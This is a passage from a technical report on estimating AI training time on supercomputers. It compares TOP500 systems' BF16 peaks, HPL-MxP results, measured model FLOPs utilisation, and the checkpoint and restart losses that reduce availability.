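| HPC7 (6) | 24 + 228 per chip | 13,736 MI300A | 981 | 13.5 | 24 | Yes |
| Eagle (7) | 96 + 8 × 132 per node | 14,400 H100 | 989 | 14.2 | 25 | Yes |
| HPC6 (8) | 64 + 4 × 220 per node | 13,320 MI250X | 383 | 5.1 | 11 | No |
| Alps (10) | 72 + 132 per chip | 10,400 GH200 | 989 | 10.3 | 24 | Yes |

Fugaku, the Japanese system in ninth place, is missing from the table because its processors have no BF16 arithmetic.

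LineShine has no separate accelerators, so its row gives the number of processors. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about a brain simulation on the machine, reports 22,680 nodes with two processors each. That makes 45,360 processors, which matches the number implied by the cores column.

All nine divisions give whole numbers. A wrong figure for the cores in a chip or node would usually leave a fraction, so the accelerator counts are probably right for the systems as their owners submitted them. The full machines can differ slightly. Lockwood infers from a network diagram that LineShine has 23,552 nodes, 4% more than the list implies. The list implies 11,250 nodes for El Capitan and 9,604 for Frontier, while Dongarra's report gives El Capitan 11,520 in one place and 11,424 in another, and Frontier 9,408. Differences this small hardly matter when even a "Confident" estimate of training compute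 could be wrong by a factor of three.

The division does not test the BF16 speeds, which are not equally reliable. AMD's data sheet supports the MI300A figure, while the MI250X figure comes from a third party. The GH200 figure of 989 teraflop/s assumes that its GPU runs as fast as a standalone H100, which depends on how much power the operator lets the GPU draw.

Aurora's figure is the least certain. The 839 teraflop/s is the peak for Intel's chip at its top clock speed of 1.6 GHz, at which its FP64 peak would be about 52 teraflop/s. Aurora's Rpeak is only 31 teraflop/s per GPU, so the chips probably run well below that speed. If BF16 slows down in proportion, the machine's dense BF16 peak is nearer 32 exaflop/s than 53.5, and El Capitan has the highest peak on the list.

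### LineShine's lead in Linpack

LineShine's Rmax is 22% higher than El Capitan's, but El Capitan's dense BF16 peak is four times LineShine's. LineShine ranks seventh of the nine systems in the table by BF16 peak. HPC7 has about a quarter of LineShine's Rmax but a 23% higher BF16 peak. LineShine's listed power is also higher, at 42 megawatts against El Capitan's 30, so El Capitan offers nearly six times as much BF16 speed per megawatt.

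The reason is that LineShine's engineers built matrix units into the cores of its CPU, the LX2, while most of the other leading systems pair general-purpose CPUs with GPUs. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) describes how each unit takes two lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds the products to a grid of running totals. Lockwood thinks each list is 512 bits long, enough for eight FP64 numbers. That would make 64 products, each with one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 128 operations, which matches the rate in the Rpeak calculation. The matrix units are about four times as fast as the processor's ordinary vector units.

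This makes the LX2 unusually strong in FP64. At 60.3 teraflop/s, it is about as fast as the vector units of an MI300A. But its speed only doubles each time the number format halves in width, to 120.6 teraflop/s in 32 bits and 241.2 in 16. Tom's Hardware lists 240 teraflop/s for BF16. The MI300A has much more hardware for short formats, and its BF16 speed is sixteen times that of its FP64 vector units.

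Each LX2 also has less fast memory than an MI300A, with 32 gigabytes in its package at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 128 gigabytes at 5.3 terabytes a second. The LX2 has another 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside the package, so software on LineShine has to move data between the two kinds of memory more often, and the processor has a dedicated engine for that. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, runs on the machine, and Dongarra reports that researchers have trained scientific AI models on it. Tom's Hardware judges that LineShine leads in FP64 but is not a leading machine for AI training.

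### HPL-MxP

Alongside the main list, the TOP500 publishes results for HPL-MxP, the version of Linpack that works mostly in shorter formats. The final answer still has to be as accurate as HPL's. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, set out the method:

1. The program generates a matrix that it can factorise safely without partial pivoting.
2. It factorises the matrix in a short format, typically 16-bit, and computes an approximate solution.
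3. It measures the error of that solution in FP64 and uses the approximate L and U to correct it.
4. It repeats the correction until the answer is as accurate as HPL requires. A run that needs more than 50 rounds does not count.

Each round of the correction procedure, GMRES, takes a number of operations proportional to n², while the factorisation takes (2/3)n³, so the factorisation accounts for most of the operations when n is large. In one version that Dongarra and Luszczek describe, the matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits, much as they do in training.

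The program calculates the score by dividing HPL's operation count by the total time, including the time spent on corrections. The score is therefore the speed an ordinary FP64 run would need to finish in the same time. Dongarra and Luszczek caution that the score is not in traditional FLOP/s, because the operations use different formats at different stages.

As of June 2026, the four highest scores were:

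| System | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Multiple of Rmax | Share of dense BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 9.2 | 38% |
| Aurora | 11.6 | 11.5 | at least 22% |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 8.4 | 78% |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 3.6 | 72% |

LineShine falls from first place to fourth on HPL-MxP, as expected from its BF16 speed, but the HPL-MxP ranking still differs from the ranking by dense BF16 peak. Frontier scores two-thirds as much as El Capitan with only a third of its peak. Power limits and differences in tuning effort may explain part of that gap.

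HPL-MxP is useful for estimating training time because its score mostly measures matrix-unit speed in short formats. Lockwood criticises this emphasis because it means the score can't be used to identify machines that are fast at FP64 science. Unlike a specification sheet, the score confirms that a machine can keep thousands of chips busy with 16-bit matrix multiplication. A score above the calculated peak for the same 16-bit format would also mean that the chip count or chip speed is wrong.

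The HPL-MxP benchmark leaves out much of what slows training down. It factorises a single enormous matrix, whereas training a language model involves many smaller multiplications with other operations between them, such as the comparisons in attention layers. The accelerators also have to combine their calculated parameter changes after every batch, and a training run lasts for weeks or months. An HPL-MxP score therefore doesn't measure training throughput, which depends on the model and the training software. Multiplying the score by MFU would double-count losses, because the score already reflects the losses of a real program.

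The TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, which solves equations whose matrices consist mostly of zeros. The chips do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory speed limits performance. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine first with 22.0 petaflop/s, followed by El Capitan with 17.4 and Fugaku with 16.0. The top two score about 1% of their Rmax. HPCG resembles many scientific simulations, but it is unsuitable for this conversion because most of the work in training is dense matrix multiplication.

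### Choosing the right speed from a specification sheet

Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the hardware skip some multiplications by zero. On recent Nvidia and AMD chips, it doubles the peak if two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. Developers normally train language models with dense matrices, which do not have that pattern. AMD's data sheet lists the MI300A's BF16 peak as 980.6 teraflop/s without sparsity and 1,961.2 with it. Using the higher figure would put El Capitan's peak at 88 exaflop/s and halve every estimate of training time.

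A figure of 1,961 teraflop/s for an MI300A could be its dense FP8 speed or its 16-bit speed with sparsity, so a reader has to check both the format and whether the figure assumes sparsity. The MI250X gets no speedup from sparsity, so its 383 teraflop/s needs no correction.

The second check is whether the machine supports the developer's training format. El Capitan's dense peak in FP8 is 88 exaflop/s, and JUPITER, HPC7, Eagle and Alps would also double their BF16 peaks. Frontier, HPC6 and Aurora have no FP8 arithmetic, and Dongarra's list of the LX2's formats does not include FP8 either. The LX2 can perform 960 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, but these can't substitute for FP8 because they have no exponent and cover a much narrower range. On Frontier, HPC6, Aurora and the machine built on the LX2, the developer would have to run the FP8 parts of training in BF16 or another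 longer format.

Training compute counts operations the same way in every format, so moving an FP8 run to Frontier would leave C unchanged. But p would have to be the BF16 speed, because Frontier doesn't support FP8. The format therefore changes the answer only on machines that support FP8, and by at most a factor of two. The difference tends to be smaller, since developers who train in FP8 usually keep some sensitive operations in longer formats. BF16 is the better default when the format is unknown, because every system in the table supports it.

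### AI chips with little FP64 hardware

The gap between Linpack rank and training speed is widening because chip makers are giving less silicon to FP64. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are slower in FP64 than the previous Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, built from Blackwell B200 chips, ranks 21st with an Rmax of 0.135 exaflop/s, one-sixteenth of LineShine's, but its peak in dense BF16 is 84% of LineShine's. Its 662,256 cores correspond to 511 nodes, each with 112 CPU cores and eight GPUs of 148 compute units. That makes 4,088 GPUs, less than a tenth of LineShine's chip count, and at about 2.25 petaflop/s each, their combined peak is 9.2 exaflop/s. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) gives CHIE-4's HPL-MxP score as 3.3 exaflop/s, which is 24.4 times its Rmax, the largest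 multiple of any system in the June 2026 results.

HPL-MxP had a similar problem with 8-bit formats. The score depends on how fast the machine does the factorisation, so switching from 16-bit to FP8 arithmetic could roughly double the score for the same problem. Lockwood reports that FP8 results began to appear around November 2025, and that the organisers then changed the rules to require at least 16 bits. Current scores therefore don't show how fast a machine would train in FP8.

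Software can also make up for missing FP64 hardware by building each FP64 result from many low-precision operations. The second version of the Ozaki scheme, the leading technique, scales two FP64 matrices to integers, divides them by each of several small integers, and keeps only the remainders. It multiplies the matrices of remainders on the fast low-precision units, then reconstructs the full product using the Chinese remainder theorem. Researchers first ran this version on 8-bit integer units. Nvidia has since reduced integer speed in some newer chips, including Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, so researchers have adapted the method to FP8.

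Satoshi Matsuoka directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, which runs Fugaku. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), he argues that FP8 units could do most of the matrix work in many FP64 programs, provided that the programs spend most of their time on matrix operations, the extra data fits in memory, and the results stay accurate enough. Some of the work would still need other kinds of arithmetic.

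If the TOP500 accepted emulated results, the Rmax of a machine full of AI chips could rise sharply without any change in how fast it trains models. The TOP500's current call for entries excludes software that emulates floating-point arithmetic "using integer arithmetic". It does not mention emulation on FP8 units, which are floating-point hardware. But it also requires about (2/3)n³ double-precision operations and excludes solutions that start in lower precision and improve by refinement, as HPL-MxP does. These rules probably exclude FP8-emulated results too, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

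The dense BF16 peak avoids the question, because emulating FP64 changes neither the number of accelerators nor their speed in BF16.

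## Step 3: estimate the share of peak speed that training sustains

The fourth term in the conversion formula, U, is the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the useful training arithmetic a machine does each second divided by its peak speed. Developers rarely publish it for their newest models, so anyone converting a run has to use a value from similar training on similar chips. Published values range from about 20% to over 50%. Much of the spread comes from real differences in hardware and scale, but some comes from researchers counting different operations or dividing by different peak speeds.

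### Calculating MFU

An operator can work out MFU from how fast the machine gets through text:

**MFU = tokens per second per chip × 6 × P / peak FLOP/s per chip**

P is the number of active parameters, as in the 6ND rule. Nvidia (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, describes a test with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token. On 1,024 H100s, Nvidia's software processed 1,412 tokens a second per chip:

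1,412 × 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) / (9.89 × 10^14) = 32%

Nvidia reports 368 teraflop/s per chip, which is 37% of the same peak. It counts 261 billion FLOP per token, while the 6ND rule gives 222 billion. The difference probably comes from attention and a module in DeepSeek-V3 that predicts additional tokens. Either count is valid, but C and U have to use the same one. Combining a C from the 6ND rule with a U of 37% would underestimate the run's duration by about 15%.

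Long texts widen the gap between the two counts. Nvidia also tested Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, on its GB300 chips. With texts of 4,096 tokens, each chip processed 6,583 tokens a second and performed 974 teraflop/s. With texts of 131,072 tokens, it processed 1,556 tokens a second but performed 1,150 teraflop/s, because most of the arithmetic was attention. Under the 6ND rule, MFU would appear to fall from 35% to 8%, even though the chips were doing more arithmetic per second. If a run trains heavily on long texts, both C and U should include attention.

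The peak speed p must also be the peak that the share was measured against. Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test did much of its arithmetic in FP8, for which an H100's peak is twice as high as for BF16, so 32% of the BF16 peak is the same speed as 16% of the FP8 peak. The percentages below are shares of the dense BF16 peak unless stated otherwise.

Some researchers instead report hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU), which counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, only 6 of every 8 FLOP are useful, so MFU is three-quarters of HFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026) lists 57.8% HFU and 46.2% MFU for PaLM, a Google language model trained on 6,144 of the company's own chips, which means about a fifth of the arithmetic was recomputation. Both measures divide by the same elapsed time, so a delay lowers them in the same proportion. That doesn't fit *MLSYSIM*'s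 explanation that communication between two groups of chips caused part of the gap.

### Where the rest of the peak speed goes

Even a single large matrix multiplication runs below the advertised speed. *Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) timed multiplications of large BF16 matrices on one chip at a time. Nvidia's A100 reached 90% of its advertised peak. Frontier's MI250X consists of two halves that software treats as separate GPUs, and one half reached 65% of its peak. For the H100, the paper cites an Nvidia benchmark that reached 82%.

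The MI250X result partly reflects the software. Frontier's HPL-MxP score is 78% of its 16-bit peak, so the hardware can exceed 65%. Singh and colleagues also found one multiplication in a 320-billion-parameter model running at 6% of peak because AMD's library handled that arrangement of the matrices in memory badly. A different arrangement cut computing time per batch from 30.1 seconds to 13.2.

The values in the matrices can also affect speed. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that a dense matrix multiplication on an Nvidia Blackwell chip took 21% less time when one matrix contained only zeros. A likely reason is that zeros use less power, which lets the chip run faster. This was a single run, but it is a reason to distrust speed tests that use unrealistic data.

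Other operations are limited by memory speed. An MI300A can perform 980.6 teraflop/s in BF16 but move only 5.3 terabytes a second to or from memory, so it must do about 185 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed. Adding two lists of BF16 numbers takes only one FLOP for every six bytes read or written, so the chip performs less than 1 teraflop/s, under 0.1% of its peak. A language model does many such operations between its matrix multiplications, for example to rescale numbers or add up results.

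Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took about 70% of the execution time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). It took under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, whose small experts produce many small multiplications. If the multiplications run at 82% of peak, a dense model could reach at most about 57% of peak on an H100, and a model like DeepSeek-V3 could reach about 41% in BF16.

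*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives another indication of how much time these smaller operations take. Its benchmark imitates training by replacing the arithmetic with timed pauses, calculated from each chip's peak speed and memory speed. On one node of LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with the same accelerators as Frontier, real training in PyTorch took about 2.5 times as long as the imitation. The real training's utilisation was therefore at most 40%, even before any communication with other nodes.

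Communication between chips is unavoidable because large models do not fit on one. Dash and colleagues calculate that a trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training. Half an MI250X has 64 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 219 of them before it processes any text. There are several ways to divide the work:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then combine their calculated parameter changes.
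- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the matrices of each layer and have to combine their partial results after every layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a different set of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next.

Tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication, so engineers usually confine it to a single node. On Frontier, the two halves of an MI250X can exchange 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with 25 between nodes. Software can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips calculate. This overlap made an 80-billion-parameter model train about 19% faster in Singh and colleagues' tests on Frontier. But communication and calculation compete for the same hardware, and Tao and colleagues found cases where overlapping them slowed the calculation by more time than it saved.

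Pipeline parallelism also leaves chips idle at the start and end of every batch. Software divides the batch into m smaller pieces, called microbatches, and passes them through s stages in turn. At first only the first stage has anything to do, and the last stage has to wait for s − 1 steps. The same thing happens in reverse as the pipeline empties. Engineers call this idle time the bubble:

**idle time / working time = (s − 1) / m**

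Dash and colleagues used 64 stages and 1,600 microbatches for their trillion-parameter model, so the bubble added 63/1,600, or about 4%, to the working time. If each chip instead holds v smaller sets of layers from different parts of the model, the bubble shrinks by a factor of v, but communication increases.

Mixture-of-experts models have further losses. Engineers usually place the experts on different chips, so each token has to travel over the network to its experts and back. Nvidia found that without optimisation this communication could take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Even after optimisation, sorting and routing the tokens added about 9% to the time for each layer. The router, the small neural network that assigns tokens to experts, may also send more tokens to some experts than to others. The other chips then have to wait for the busiest one. If it has 20% more tokens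 than average, that step takes about 20% longer.

Developers train the router to spread tokens evenly by adding a penalty for imbalance. Tao and colleagues found that a router can learn to reduce the penalty while the imbalance grows. However, in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary routing with forced even routing. Training slowed down similarly in both cases as they added chips, so uneven load did not explain the slowdown in their tests.

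A mixture-of-experts model is also harder to run efficiently because some of the memory, communication and computation it needs depends on its total parameters. Even when an expert processes few tokens, the chips have to store it, exchange changes to its parameters and update them. In Tao and colleagues' early tests, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed.

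Recomputation is the last of the main losses. Tao and colleagues found that repeating the forward pass for every block of layers reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth. The drop in speed was slightly smaller than the quarter expected from the operation count.

### Adding chips to a fixed batch

A run on a whole supercomputer would use many more chips than most of these tests. If the batch grows in proportion, each chip has as much work as before, and utilisation often falls only slightly. But developers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely. Training updates the model's parameters once per batch, using an average over all the text in that batch. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, a larger batch makes the average only slightly more accurate, so the model learns less from each token.

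With a fixed batch size, doubling the number of chips halves each chip's work. The matrices become smaller, so the chips do less arithmetic for every byte they fetch. Less of the communication can overlap with calculation, and there are fewer microbatches to fill the pipeline.

If Dash and colleagues' trillion-parameter model were trained on all of Frontier, the chips could be idle for more than half of the run, by the bubble formula. Each copy of the model occupied 512 half-chips, so the whole machine could hold 150 copies. Dash and colleagues put the largest batch used for an open model at about 16 million tokens, or 8,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, which would give each copy about 53 microbatches. The bubble would then be 63/53 of the working time. On 3,072 half-chips, with only six copies, the chips would be idle for less than 5% of the run. To reduce the idle time on the full machine, a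 developer would use fewer stages or interleaved layers, but would have to accept more communication.

Measured losses vary with how far the researchers stretched the batch:

- Dash and colleagues retained 87% of the speed per chip when they scaled the trillion-parameter model to 3,072 half-chips with a batch of about 8,000 texts.
- Meta's MFU for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 43% to 41% when the company doubled the number of H100s from 8,192 to 16,384 without changing the batch.
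- *AERIS* (2025), which describes a weather model trained on Aurora, reports that quadrupling the nodes on a batch of only 140 samples reduced efficiency to 64%.

### Measurements on ranked supercomputers

In their 2023 tests on Frontier, Dash and colleagues reached 38.4% of peak speed with a model of 22 billion parameters, 36.1% with 175 billion and 32.0% with one trillion. The one-trillion figure comes from a short speed test of only ten iterations, each of which processes one batch. When the batch size grew with the number of chips, the speed per chip held steady up to 3,072 half-chips, which is only 4% of Frontier.

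The paper's figures count the operations the hardware performed. According to the paper, these closely match the operations the model requires. That is hard to reconcile with the recomputation used for the two larger models. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, MFU was about 27% for the 175-billion-parameter model and 24% for the largest one.

Singh and colleagues used much larger shares of three machines to test AxoNN, their software for training across many chips. On Perlmutter, an A100-based system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, they reached 48.5% of peak with 4,096 GPUs. On Frontier, utilisation fell from 41.1% with 512 half-chips to 36.3% with 8,192 and 22.0% with 32,768 (43% of the machine). On Alps, it fell from 30.6% with 1,024 GPUs to 23.4% with 6,144. They increased model size with the number of chips, which kept the work per chip roughly constant. They attribute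 the sharp drop at 32,768 half-chips to communication.

They also divided each speed by the peak they had measured on single chips, which raises Frontier's share from 22.0% to 33.8% and Alps' from 23.4% to 28.6%. The measured peak is a fairer basis for judging the software, but the conversion formula uses the advertised peak, so it needs the lower percentages.

Singh and colleagues appear to include recomputed work in their FLOP counts. They estimate that training an 80-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens would take 25.5 days with 8,192 half-chips. At the 571 petaflop/s they report for that setup, training would take 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 7.9 per parameter per token instead of 6. The MFU was therefore closer to 28% than 36%. If recomputation took a similar share in their other tests, the same correction would reduce the MFU of their largest runs on Frontier and Alps to about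 17% and 18%.

The Swiss language model Apertus provides better evidence, because its developers trained it fully on Alps. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens and about 6 million GPU-hours:

(6.74 × 10^24) / (6 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14) = 32%

The 6ND rule gives 29%. The GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime and some slow early work, which is appropriate for U because availability accounts for interruptions separately.

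*AERIS* reports training a 40-billion-parameter weather model on 10,080 of Aurora's nodes (60,480 GPUs), almost the entire machine. The run sustained 10.21 exaflop/s, including the time to load data and combine parameter changes. The reported MFU is 38.4%, but dividing the speed per GPU by the paper's stated peak of 458 teraflop/s gives 36.9%. Intel's peak for the chip's top clock speed is 839 teraflop/s, and the run sustained only 20% of that. A conversion for Aurora can therefore use 37% of a machine peak of about 29 exaflop/s, or 20% of 53.5 exaflop/s. Applying 37% to the higher peak would overstate the sustained speed.

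This is the strongest evidence that training can use nearly a whole supercomputer efficiently. It may not carry over to language models, and the team's other models did worse on Aurora, at 21.6% to 28.8% of peak. One of them, with 80 billion parameters, reached 24% with a batch of only 260 samples. Vooturi and colleagues trained language models on Aurora, including one with 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion were active. They scaled it from 384 to 12,288 half-GPUs and kept about 90% of the speed per chip, but they didn't report a percentage of peak.

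The table lists the main results. The last column excludes recomputed work where there is enough evidence to do so, and uses the 458 teraflop/s peak for Aurora.

| System and source | Model size (parameters) | Accelerators | Reported share of peak | Estimated MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (Dash and colleagues) | 1 trillion | up to 1,536 | 32.0% | 24–32% |
| Frontier (Singh and colleagues) | 80 billion | 4,096 | 36.3% | 28% |
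| Frontier (Singh and colleagues) | 320 billion | 16,384 | 22.0% | 17% |
| Perlmutter (Singh and colleagues) | 40 billion | 4,096 | 48.5% | 37% |
| Alps (Singh and colleagues) | 60 billion | 6,144 | 23.4% | 18% |
| Alps (*Apertus*) | 70 billion | about 4,096 | none given | 29–32% |
| Aurora (*AERIS*) | 40 billion (weather) | 60,480 | 38.4% | 37% |

Researchers have also trained a large weather model on JUPITER, when about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes were available to them (*4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*, 2026). For language models, Alps is the best guide to JUPITER. Both have the same type of chip, and Raffi and colleagues list the same network speed for each, 200 gigabits a second.

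El Capitan appears to have no published measurement of language-model training. Its HPL-MxP score is 38% of its BF16 peak, but the ratio of training speed to HPL-MxP speed varies widely on other machines. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026) reports a score of 11.64 exaflop/s on 9,500 nodes, and the weather model reached 83% of that speed per node. On Frontier, Singh and colleagues' largest run reached only 28% of the HPL-MxP speed per chip. Applying those ratios to El Capitan gives 11% to 31% of its BF16 peak. Better software could raise both the score and the training speed, but 40% would be optimistic on present evidence.

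For LineShine, the available figures come from training a model of how atoms interact. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports 1.03 exaflop/s on 20,480 nodes, or 21.0% of the 32-bit peak, which applies because the researchers counted 32-bit operations. That speed includes about 24 minutes of start-up, which would hardly matter in a run lasting months. Excluding start-up, the speed was 1.20 exaflop/s, or 24% of the same peak.

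LineShine's BF16 peak is twice as high, so the same speed is 12% of it. If the researchers had used BF16, the run might have gone up to twice as fast, which gives a range of 12% to 24% of the BF16 peak. This range is a rough guide because the model's calculations are less regular than a language model's. The team's software optimisations, including better use of LineShine's fast memory, cut the time for each training step from 40.7 seconds to 8.1. When the team went from using an eighth of the machine to all of it, efficiency fell to 51% with a fixed batch size but stayed at 90% when the batch grew with the share of the machine in use.

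### Industrial clusters

AI companies have often reported higher utilisation than researchers on public supercomputers, though some of the older results used a counting method that gives higher figures. The 2021 Megatron-LM paper reported 52% of peak for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. Singh and colleagues took their counting method from that paper, so the 52% probably includes recomputation too, in which case MFU would be about 39%. Their survey also lists 55% for ByteDance's MegaScale on 12,288 A100s and 45% for a Google test on more than 50,000 of its own chips. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, depending on chip count and text length.

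Most of the newer measurements are for mixture-of-experts models. The table uses Nvidia's 2026 results for texts of 4,096 tokens and assumes a BF16 peak of 2.5 petaflop/s for the GB200 and GB300.

| Model | Chip | Format | Tokens per second per chip | Share of BF16 peak, Nvidia's count | Share of BF16 peak, 6ND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | FP8 | 1,412 | 37% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | BF16 | 3,298 | 34% | 29% |
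| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | FP8 | 4,020 | 42% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | FP8 | 4,730 | 49% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | H100 | BF16 | 2,132 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | BF16 | 5,100 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | FP8 | 6,212 | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB300 | FP8 | 6,583 | 39% | 35% |

Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles the GB200's peak, but both models trained only 22% faster. FP8 speeds up the matrix multiplications, but much of the other work takes as long as before. There are also new delays, because the chips finish some operations before the CPUs can issue the next. Using the FP8 peak for p therefore requires a much lower U, about 18% for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200. Nvidia's software also supports FP4, a 4-bit format, but its throughput results cover only BF16 and FP8. FP4 would not help on El Capitan or JUPITER, because their chips have no FP4 arithmetic.

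Nvidia tested at most 1,024 chips and forced the router to spread tokens evenly, so these figures are probably higher than a large run would achieve. Tao and colleagues, mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 858 useful teraflop/s per chip on 512 Nvidia B300s, using FP8 and recomputation with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model. That is 34% to 38% of the B300's BF16 peak, if the peak is between 2.25 and 2.5 petaflop/s.

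A machine's layout matters more for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips with fast links, so Nvidia could spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over 64 chips without leaving the rack. On H100s, the same arrangement covered eight nodes, and communication between nodes would have taken nearly half of each step with standard software. El Capitan, Frontier, Alps and JUPITER have only four accelerators per node, so even more of the tokens would have to cross the slower network between nodes.

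### A defensible range

For a dense language model on a ranked supercomputer, an MFU of 25% to 40% is reasonable. Apertus, Meta's lower figures and the large weather model on Aurora all fall within that range. For a mixture-of-experts model, 20% to 35% is safer, and reaching the upper end would probably require FP8 and nearly even routing. When the design is unknown, 30% falls within both ranges. A conversion for El Capitan should give the lower values more weight, because 30% is near the top of what its HPL-MxP score suggests.

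The best reason to use a value above these ranges is a measurement that excludes recomputed work and comes from the same machine, with a similar model and number of chips. FP8 can also justify a higher share of the BF16 peak on a machine that supports it, but Nvidia's results suggest an increase of only about a fifth. Reaching 50% would require both efficient software and fast links between many more chips than a typical supercomputer node contains.

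Values of 10% to 20% are plausible when the software is new to the hardware or the batch is too small for the machine. This range applies to LineShine until someone measures language-model training on it in BF16. It also applies to a run across most of Frontier, unless the developers can avoid the losses that Singh and colleagues found at less than half that scale. Vooturi and colleagues made their mixture-of-experts models train 1.35 to 1.71 times as fast on Aurora by rewriting parts of the software, so a low result from an early test can understate what a developer would achieve after months of tuning.

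## Step 4: allow for interruptions and shared use

The last term in the conversion formula, availability (A), is the share of calendar time the run spends making progress that the developer keeps.

Researchers often measure throughput over a few minutes. Dash and colleagues, for example, timed their trillion-parameter model on Frontier for only ten iterations. A test this short rarely includes a hardware failure, and it leaves out the time a job spends starting up, saving its work and recovering. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) divides a job's elapsed time into productive training, the only phase that improves the model, and seven other phases: scheduling, hardware setup, initialisation, compilation, checkpointing, recovery and shutdown.

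A short test can also miss periods when a job runs slowly without stopping. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) notes that a single slow GPU can slow down thousands of others. *TrainMover* (2024) cites research in which background tasks and network faults slowed training by about 35% on average. An MFU averaged over a whole run already includes these slow periods, but one from a short test may need to be lowered.

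### How often a large job fails

In ordinary training, the chips have to combine their results after every batch, so the failure of one usually stops the whole job. If each chip causes r failures an hour, the average time between failures for a job on N chips is:

**time between failures = 1 / (N × r)**

Doubling the number of chips therefore halves the time between failures. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that confirm this relationship for jobs on more than 32 GPUs.

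*Checkmate* (2025) gives the rate for Llama 3 as 2.0 × 10^-5 failures per GPU-hour, which is one failure per GPU every 5.7 years. The rate covers all unexpected interruptions, whatever part of the system caused them. El Capitan has 45,000 accelerators, so at the same rate a job on the whole machine would fail every

1 / (45,000 × 2.0 × 10^-5) = 1.11 hours, or 4,000 seconds.

### What each failure costs

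The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, engineers or automatic tools replace the faulty part, restart the job and load the last checkpoint. The job then repeats any work it did after that checkpoint.

Suppose that saving a checkpoint stops training for S seconds, the job saves one every T seconds, failures come every F seconds, and a restart takes R seconds. The share of time lost is approximately:

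**S/T + T/(2F) + R/F**

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The third is restarting. Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

**T = √(2 × S × F)**

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule, after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. For El Capitan, assume that a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and a restart takes ten minutes. The best interval is then

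√(2 × 30 × 4,000) = 490 seconds,

or about eight minutes, and the losses are:

| Loss | Calculation | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Saving checkpoints | 30 / 490 | 6% |
| Repeating lost work | 490 / (2 × 4,000) | 6% |
| Restarting | 600 / 4,000 | 15% |
| Total | | 27% |

The availability is therefore about 73%, and the exact interval has little effect on it. *SPARe* gives a newer formula that also accounts for restart time. Its best interval is 556 seconds, but the total loss hardly changes.

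The restart time matters much more. Availability would fall to 63% if a restart took 1,000 seconds and rise to 86% if it took one minute. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains why restarts are slow. The software first has to detect the failure. The chips then have to set up their communication groups again, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. Each GPU also has to load hundreds of gigabytes of data. A ten-minute restart for 45,000 accelerators therefore already assumes good software.

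The 30 seconds for a checkpoint depends on the storage system. At a full write speed of three terabytes a second, saving the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds. But *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, found that checkpoint saves reached only 16% of the storage system's write bandwidth. At 16%, the save would take 29 seconds.

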